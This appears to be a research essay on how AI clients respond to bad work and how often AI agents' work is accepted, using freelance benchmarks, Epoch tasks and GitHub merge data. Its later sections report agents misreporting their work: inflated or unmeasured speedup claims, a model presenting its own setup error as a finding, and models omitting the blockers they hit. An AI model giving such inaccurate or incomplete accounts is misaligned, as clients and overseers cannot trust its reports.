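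*Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (Chu and Huang, 2026) compares seven models' decisions with the mathematically best ones in 324 scenarios. In each scenario, a model decides three times whether to rely on a partner, check its work, help it or take over, and the prompt gives the costs and probabilities. GPT-5.6 Sol made all three decisions correctly in 97% of scenarios, while the other models did so in 57% to 82%.

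In one group of scenarios, the most common mistake was buying checks that cost more than they were worth. Claude Sonnet 5 bought a check in 29 of the 32 scenarios where none was worthwhile, and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 26. In one case, six of the seven models paid 0.30 for a check that reduced their expected losses by only 0.046. More than half of the unnecessary checks would have been worthless even if free, because no result could have changed the best decision.

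Some models also overreacted when choosing contracts. In one scenario, the best choice was to keep the basic contract after a partner succeeded and switch to one with performance incentives after a partner failed. Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 instead chose the performance contract after a success and an even more protective one after a failure. Both were right to choose more protection after a failure than after a success, but they paid for too much each time.

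A client who stops giving a worker tasks also stops learning whether that worker is reliable, so another task can be worthwhile even when the client has doubts. Chu and Huang included 15 scenarios in which the best first decision cost slightly more immediately but revealed who was reliable. GPT-5.6 Sol made that decision in all 15, Claude Sonnet 5 in one and Claude Haiku 4.5 in none. Yet Claude Sonnet 5 bought the same kind of information in all seven comparable scenarios that offered it through a separate audit instead of a trial order.

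Giving the models exact probabilities of the partner's reliability hardly helped. GPT-6 Luna corrected four of its six mistakes but made three new ones. Estimating a worker's reliability and deciding what to do about it seem to be separate problems.

Models that are willing to punish can also do it badly. In group experiments, each member decides how much to put into a shared pot and can pay to fine the others. Fines raise contributions among people. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) found that models paid for fines in a median of 97% of runs, but contributions fell in four of nine models. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) suggests one reason. The models that punished the wrong members picked the most conspicuous contributor from the first round, regardless of what anyone had done before. Similarly,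 workers have no reason to check the prices if a client fires them regardless of what they report.

### Why the results differ

The expert market suggests that AI clients let bad work pass, Diagon suggests that they usually penalize it, and the escape room suggests that they adjust their checking to a partner's record. The model version can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-5.1 was the careless client in the expert market and the most successful player in the escape room. The experiments also gave the clients very different choices:

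| | Expert market | Diagon | Escape room |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response to bad work | Visit another expert or stay away | Pay as little as half | Check more |
| Immediate cost to the client | Giving up a low price | None, since the client keeps the money | One coin per check |
| Evidence of bad work | A low payoff | The work itself | Conflicting answers or a failed escape |
| Can the worker adapt? | Yes | Yes | No |

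A simple explanation is that AI clients readily penalize bad work when they lose nothing by it. In Diagon, the client gains from cutting a worker's pay, so it also has a reason to underpay for good work. In the expert market, a client must turn down an attractive price today to discourage cheating later. This is closer to dropping a cheap but careless worker, so the expert market result gives more reason to doubt that the threat of termination will discipline workers.

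Prompts may matter too. Diagon prompts the client for a verdict on every job, while the clients in the expert market had to work out from a list of prices and payoffs that an expert had cheated them. Chen also set GPT-5.1's reasoning to "high". According to *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Kirshner and colleagues found that models acting as clients preferred enforceable incentive contracts to arrangements based on trust. Such a contract reduces the client's need to carry out a threat later.

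Market rules can also make enforcement worthwhile for the client. In *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o played buyers and sellers in an online shop. Sellers earned $6 for selling a bad product as a good one and $4 for honestly selling a good one. With ratings alone, all sellers planned to cheat near the end, and about 63% planned to return under a new name.

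Lei and colleagues then let sellers back their claims with an $8 deposit. A buyer could challenge a claim for $1 and collect the deposit if the claim was false. Sales of falsely described products fell from about 46 to 14 per run, while total sales rose from 357 to 462. Buyers had little reason to lie, because a product's true quality was always revealed and a false challenge cost them $1 and gained them nothing. The price report has no such check, so somebody would have to look up the prices.

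The size of the improvement also depends on the other rules. Runs in which sellers could message one another and faced financial pressure averaged fewer than ten false sales, even with ratings alone.

A worker's record can't affect hiring if clients don't compare workers. In *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), AI customers mostly took the first proposal they received, which gave the fastest business a 10- to 30-fold advantage. In some conditions, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never waited for a second proposal. An operator selling to such clients would gain more by spending money on answering faster than on checking prices.

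## How often AI agents' work is accepted in practice

Researchers have now tested AI agents on a lot of real work, but the person judging it is usually an evaluator hired to imagine what a client would accept, rather than a client who ordered the work and could order more. The exceptions are mostly in software, where the people who accept an agent's code have to keep working with it.

### Freelance projects that professionals had already done

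*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI agents on 240 projects that human professionals had already completed, most of them found through freelance platforms. The projects include video games, floor plans, product designs and data analysis. The median project took the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. An agent gets the same brief and files as the professional, and three trained evaluators independently compare the two results. The agent passes if most evaluators find its work at least as good as the professional's and think a "reasonable client" would accept it.

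The best agent passed 2.5% of the projects in October 2025. The mid-2026 scores below come from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, and the November ones from the product page for Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*:

| Published | Agent or model | Projects passed |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | GPT-5 | 1.7% |
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| Mid-2026 | GPT-5.5 | 6.3% |
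| Mid-2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
| Mid-2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 17.9% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% |
| November 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

Some of the improvement by mid-2026 came from better software around the models, which the Center for AI Safety upgraded at the same time.

With the wholesaler's costs from the section on checking, a result is worth checking if its chance of being good is between 20% and 95%. By that rule, the best agents' work became worth checking within a year, but no agent is close to being reliable enough for its work to be accepted unchecked. The 20% threshold would be lower for a large project that is quick to judge. The evaluators in 2025 needed only 11 minutes on average, but they could compare the agent's work with a professional's version, which a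 client who hires an agent instead of a professional doesn't have.

Many of the early failures were also easy to spot. About 36% of the agents' results were incomplete and 18% had corrupted or unusable files. Some videos lasted eight seconds when the brief asked for eight minutes. An agent that stops making such mistakes will pass more often, but its remaining failures will probably be harder for a client to notice.

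The evaluators agreed with one another 94.4% of the time, but two evaluators who each passed a random 2.5% of projects would agree about as often (95%). Mazeika and colleagues also audited every result marked as a success, so the low 2025 scores are unlikely to be overestimates. Agreement matters more when the pass rate is 41%, because evaluators then have many more passes to disagree about.

The standard is in one way stricter than a real client's, because a client may accept mediocre work to avoid a dispute, while these evaluators had nothing to lose by rejecting it. The index also measures only acceptance, since the evaluators never decided whether to give the agent another project.

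### A second attempt after feedback

Clients on freelance platforms can ask for changes instead of rejecting the work outright. In *UpBench* (2025), Yi, Liu and colleagues, who work at Upwork, studied how much this helps AI agents. They took 322 simple fixed-price jobs that clients had paid for on the platform. Experienced freelancers turned each job into a list of 5 to 20 requirements and judged the agents' work against it. A job counted as complete only if the agent met every requirement that the freelancers had labeled critical or important. When an agent failed, it usually got their comments and one more try:

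| Model | Complete at first attempt | Complete after feedback | Second attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 39.8% | 51.2% | 23.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19.9% | 32.3% | 18.0% |
| GPT-5 | 19.6% | 33.5% | 19.0% |

Some of these gains may not come from the feedback. Agents' results vary between attempts, so some would have succeeded on a second attempt without any comments. Yi and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test this. The agents were also revising the same job, so the results don't show that they would have done better on the next one.

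A second attempt is worthwhile only for jobs above a certain value. Suppose writing the comments and judging the new version costs $10, and the failed version is worthless. The job must then be worth at least $43 to the client with Claude Sonnet 4, and at least $56 with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Feedback also helped more with some kinds of work than with others. Claude Sonnet 4's completion rate rose from 68% to 84% in web and software development, but only from 21% to 27% in administrative support, which is mostly data entry and transcription and so is the closest category to the Friday price report.

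GPT-5 completed 19.6% of these jobs but only 1.7% of the projects in the Remote Labor Index. Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 19.9% and 0.8%. The Upwork jobs were smaller and simpler, which probably explains much of the difference, but the two studies also judged work differently, and that may have contributed. Mazeika and colleagues chose not to use lists of requirements because a result could meet every item and still fall short of professional standards. Yi and colleagues warn that their own lists don't capture everything real clients care about, such as taste, polish and communication.

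### An employer that tests agents on its own work

In October 2026, Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, gave six models 11 of its everyday work tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) write in *We tried to automate Epoch* that Epoch would have rejected or revised every one of those results if a person had submitted it.

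Epoch tested six newer models in November. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none met Epoch's standard for employees on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 came closest, at 82%, compared with 65% for GPT-6.2 Astra. Two Claude models reached the level Epoch expects of a contractor on one task, analyzing a data center.

One reason the same model can pass 41% of freelance projects and none of Epoch's tasks is that an agent can meet most requirements on average but rarely meet all of them in a single task. If a task has ten requirements and an agent independently meets each with a probability of 65%, it meets all ten 1.3% of the time. If the probability is 82%, it meets all ten 14% of the time.

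Epoch's result of zero also partly reflects how it chooses tasks. It used to include a basic chart, but removed it because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable one at the first try. If Epoch keeps removing tasks once agents can do them, its results will keep showing that agents fail. The chart is more interesting than the failures because Epoch was a real client for it, accepted the agent's work, and now partly automates that step in its daily work.

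### Code changes that maintainers merge

The largest record of real decisions comes from GitHub, where many software projects keep their code. A person or an AI agent can propose a change to a project by opening a pull request. The project's maintainers then merge it into the code or close it.

*When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (2026) examined 33,596 pull requests by five coding agents. Maintainers merged 71.5%, closed 21.6% without merging and had not yet decided on the rest. But 21,799 of the requests came from OpenAI's Codex, and maintainers merged 82.6% of those, compared with about 51% of the requests from the other four agents.

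Acceptance also depends on the type of task. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) reports merge rates of 84% for documentation changes, 64% for bug fixes and 55% for attempts to make a program faster. An agent that mostly corrects documentation can therefore have a better record than a more capable one that takes on hard problems. This may be one reason studies rank the agents differently. Codex comes first in *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review*, while Claude comes first in *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026), even though developers mostly used Claude in larger and more complex projects.

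Maintainers accept agents' changes less often than people's. According to *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026), earlier studies found this gap within the same popular projects. They also found it between Claude Code's pull requests and those its users had written themselves for the same projects. The second comparison is more convincing because it rules out the possibility that agents fare worse only because the people running them are strangers to the maintainers.

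Maintainers are much less likely to merge an agent's change when it comes from an account with no connection to the project. In *Merged, Not Measured* (2026), Qi, Li and colleagues followed 1,262 agent changes meant to make software faster. Maintainers had decided on 1,105 of them, merging 77% of those submitted from a project owner's account, 51% of those from an established contributor's, and three of the 48 from accounts with no connection to the project.

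### Merging without a review

These merge rates don't always measure the judgment of an independent client. Qi and colleagues checked who had merged each change:

| Agent | Changes decided | Merged | Merges by the account that opened the request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 408 | 73% | 81% |
| Claude Code | 51 | 73% | 84% |
| Jules | 15 | 73% | 0% |
| Copilot | 397 | 50% | 0% |
| Cursor | 89 | 42% | 95% |
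| Devin | 145 | 30% | 0% |

With Codex, Claude Code and Cursor, the person running the agent opens the pull request and usually merges it too. Such merges make up about half of all merges in the study. With the other three agents, a bot account opens the pull request and someone else has to merge it, though that person may have asked for the work. In one of the study's examples, the maintainer who merged a change by Devin appears to have asked for it, although a second maintainer approved it first.

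When people merged their own agent's work, they did so within an hour in 209 of 306 cases, and 97% of those quick merges have no written comments. One project owner merged a change by Codex after four minutes. The change was supposed to save the result of a calculation for reuse, but the code never stored it, so the program kept repeating the calculation.

People who use these agents can read the code on their own computers before they open the pull request, so a quick merge may still follow a careful review. But an outsider can't tell whether the approval was careful, just as they can't tell whether a client on Upwork read the work or let the review deadline pass.

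The AI agent Devin closes its own pull request after a week without activity, whereas a freelancer gets paid if the client doesn't respond. Devin did this 37 times in this study, and in 26 of those cases no person had written anything. All 37 are recorded as rejections. Excluding them would raise Devin's merge rate from 30% to 41%.

Even when a person rejects an agent's work, they often give no reason. Qi and colleagues found no stated reason for 61% of the 480 rejections. Maintainers closed 37% within a day without comment, and asked for a measurement of the promised improvement in only 3% of cases.

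### Whether the accepted changes work

Speed is easier to verify than most qualities of a program, because anyone can run the old and new versions and compare the times. Qi and colleagues did this for 30 merged changes by AI agents. Eighteen delivered the speedup the agent had claimed, three delivered a smaller one, and nine made no significant difference or slowed the program down. Fourteen of the 30 changed how the program behaved on inputs its tests didn't cover.

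Qi and colleagues also tried 30 rejected changes whose descriptions included a measurement, and managed to run 23. The claimed improvement held up fully in six cases, partly in four and not at all in 13. The maintainers therefore seem somewhat able to tell good changes from bad ones, but they merged many bad ones and rejected some good ones. The two samples aren't strictly comparable, because the researchers picked them differently and tested the merged changes more thoroughly. They also chose merged changes that were practical to rebuild and run, so 18 in 30 is not an estimate for all merged changes.

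Of the 23 rejected changes, 13 passed the tests they had added or altered. In several cases, the old code also passed the new tests, so those tests didn't check for the improvement. Maintainers were no more likely to merge changes that came with tests than changes without them. They may have recognized that many of the tests were weak evidence, or they may not have looked at them.

A client who checked only whether the tests passed would have accepted those 13 changes.

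### Why the agent's own account is weak evidence

A maintainer who doesn't run the code can still read the agent's description of its change, but some rejected changes show how misleading these descriptions can be. One agent claimed to have cut a program's processor use by 98%, but its change increased the processor time per query. Another reported speeds from before and after its change, but had measured the same version both times. A third described an improvement that wasn't in the code it submitted.

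Questioning the agent sometimes helps, but the reviewer has to be suspicious enough to ask. When a reviewer asked Copilot what one of its changes would save "in real world terms", it replied that the gains were "much smaller than initially described". The maintainers closed the pull request four hours after it opened.

More capable models make this kind of mistake too. Epoch asked GPT-6 Astra to run a small experiment on other models, and it set their output limit so low that 22% of runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models, according to Hong and colleagues. Someone who read only the conclusion would have no reason to suspect the output limit.

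An agent can also mislead a client by leaving something out. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that its new models, GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, took fewer improper actions than GPT-6 Astra in simulated workplace tasks. But in two other tests, they more often failed to mention what had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in Codex substantially reduce these omissions.

Suppose an agent preparing the price report can't open one competitor's website. If it mentions this, the wholesaler can look up that competitor's prices in a few minutes. If it fills in last week's prices without comment, the report looks complete and the wholesaler may accept it. The harm is the same whether the agent hides the problem deliberately or omits it by mistake.

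### Does rejection improve an agent's later work?

An agent's record in a project strongly predicts whether maintainers will merge its next change. In Qi and colleagues' data, the merge rate is between 31% and 37% for agents with a poor record or none, and 70% for those with a good one. The merge rate rises even more, from 33% to 84%, with the share of other agent changes the project had merged before.

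Differences in how willing projects are to accept AI-written code could produce this pattern on their own, even if agents don't learn from rejection and maintainers don't learn whom to trust. Suppose half of all projects merge 85% of an agent's changes, the other half merge 30%, and these rates stay fixed whatever the agent does. The chance that a project merges the agent's next change would then be 71% after one merge and 40% after one rejection, which is close to the real figures.

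If agents improved through experience with a project, merge rates should tend to rise as the project goes on. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* divided projects' histories into four periods and found that the rates went up and down. It suggests that the rate rose after the second period because the agents had come to understand the software better. However, the agents' developers may also have released better models in the meantime, and the rate fell slightly again in the fourth period.

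Clients who switch agents can also make agents appear to be learning. Suppose Codex and Devin each submit half of all changes, and maintainers merge 73% of Codex's and 30% of Devin's. The overall merge rate is then 51.5%. If people move to Codex until it submits 80% of the changes, the rate rises to 64.4%, though neither agent has improved. Something like this probably happened in 2025. From January to April, nearly all the changes in Qi and colleagues' data came from Devin, and maintainers merged almost none of them. From May onward, when other agents supplied most of the changes, the monthly merge rate stayed between 53% and 69%.

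Devin's own rate must have risen too, because it averaged 30% over the whole period. Its developer may have improved it, or people may have used it on projects more willing to accept its work. Rejections could have contributed to either change, but the data can't show whether they did.

Retraining can have an even larger effect than switching. Claude Fable 5.1 passed 17.9% of the projects in the Remote Labor Index, and its successor passed 41.3%. A client who returned after the upgrade would have seen a large improvement whether or not they had rejected the first model's work. Rejections may influence what developers work on, but one client's decision can hardly have much effect on a model with many thousands of users.

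None of these datasets shows that rejecting an agent's work improves its performance on a later task. Upwork's study comes closest, since the agents did better after freelancers criticized their work, but only on the same job, and the study had no comparison group.

A proper test would keep the model, its instructions and its computing budget fixed, so that switching or retraining the model couldn't affect the result. After each rejection, the researchers would decide at random whether to add the rejection and the reviewer's comments to the notes that the agent reads before its next task. Reviewers who didn't know which notes the agent had read would then judge its work on new tasks. A third group of agents would get the same comments without being told that the work was rejected, to separate the effect of useful advice from that of the rejection itself.

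This would test only how the agent responds to a rejection. The operator might also respond to lost income by paying for more checking. To measure that, researchers would need to know how much computing the operator used on each task before and after clients left.
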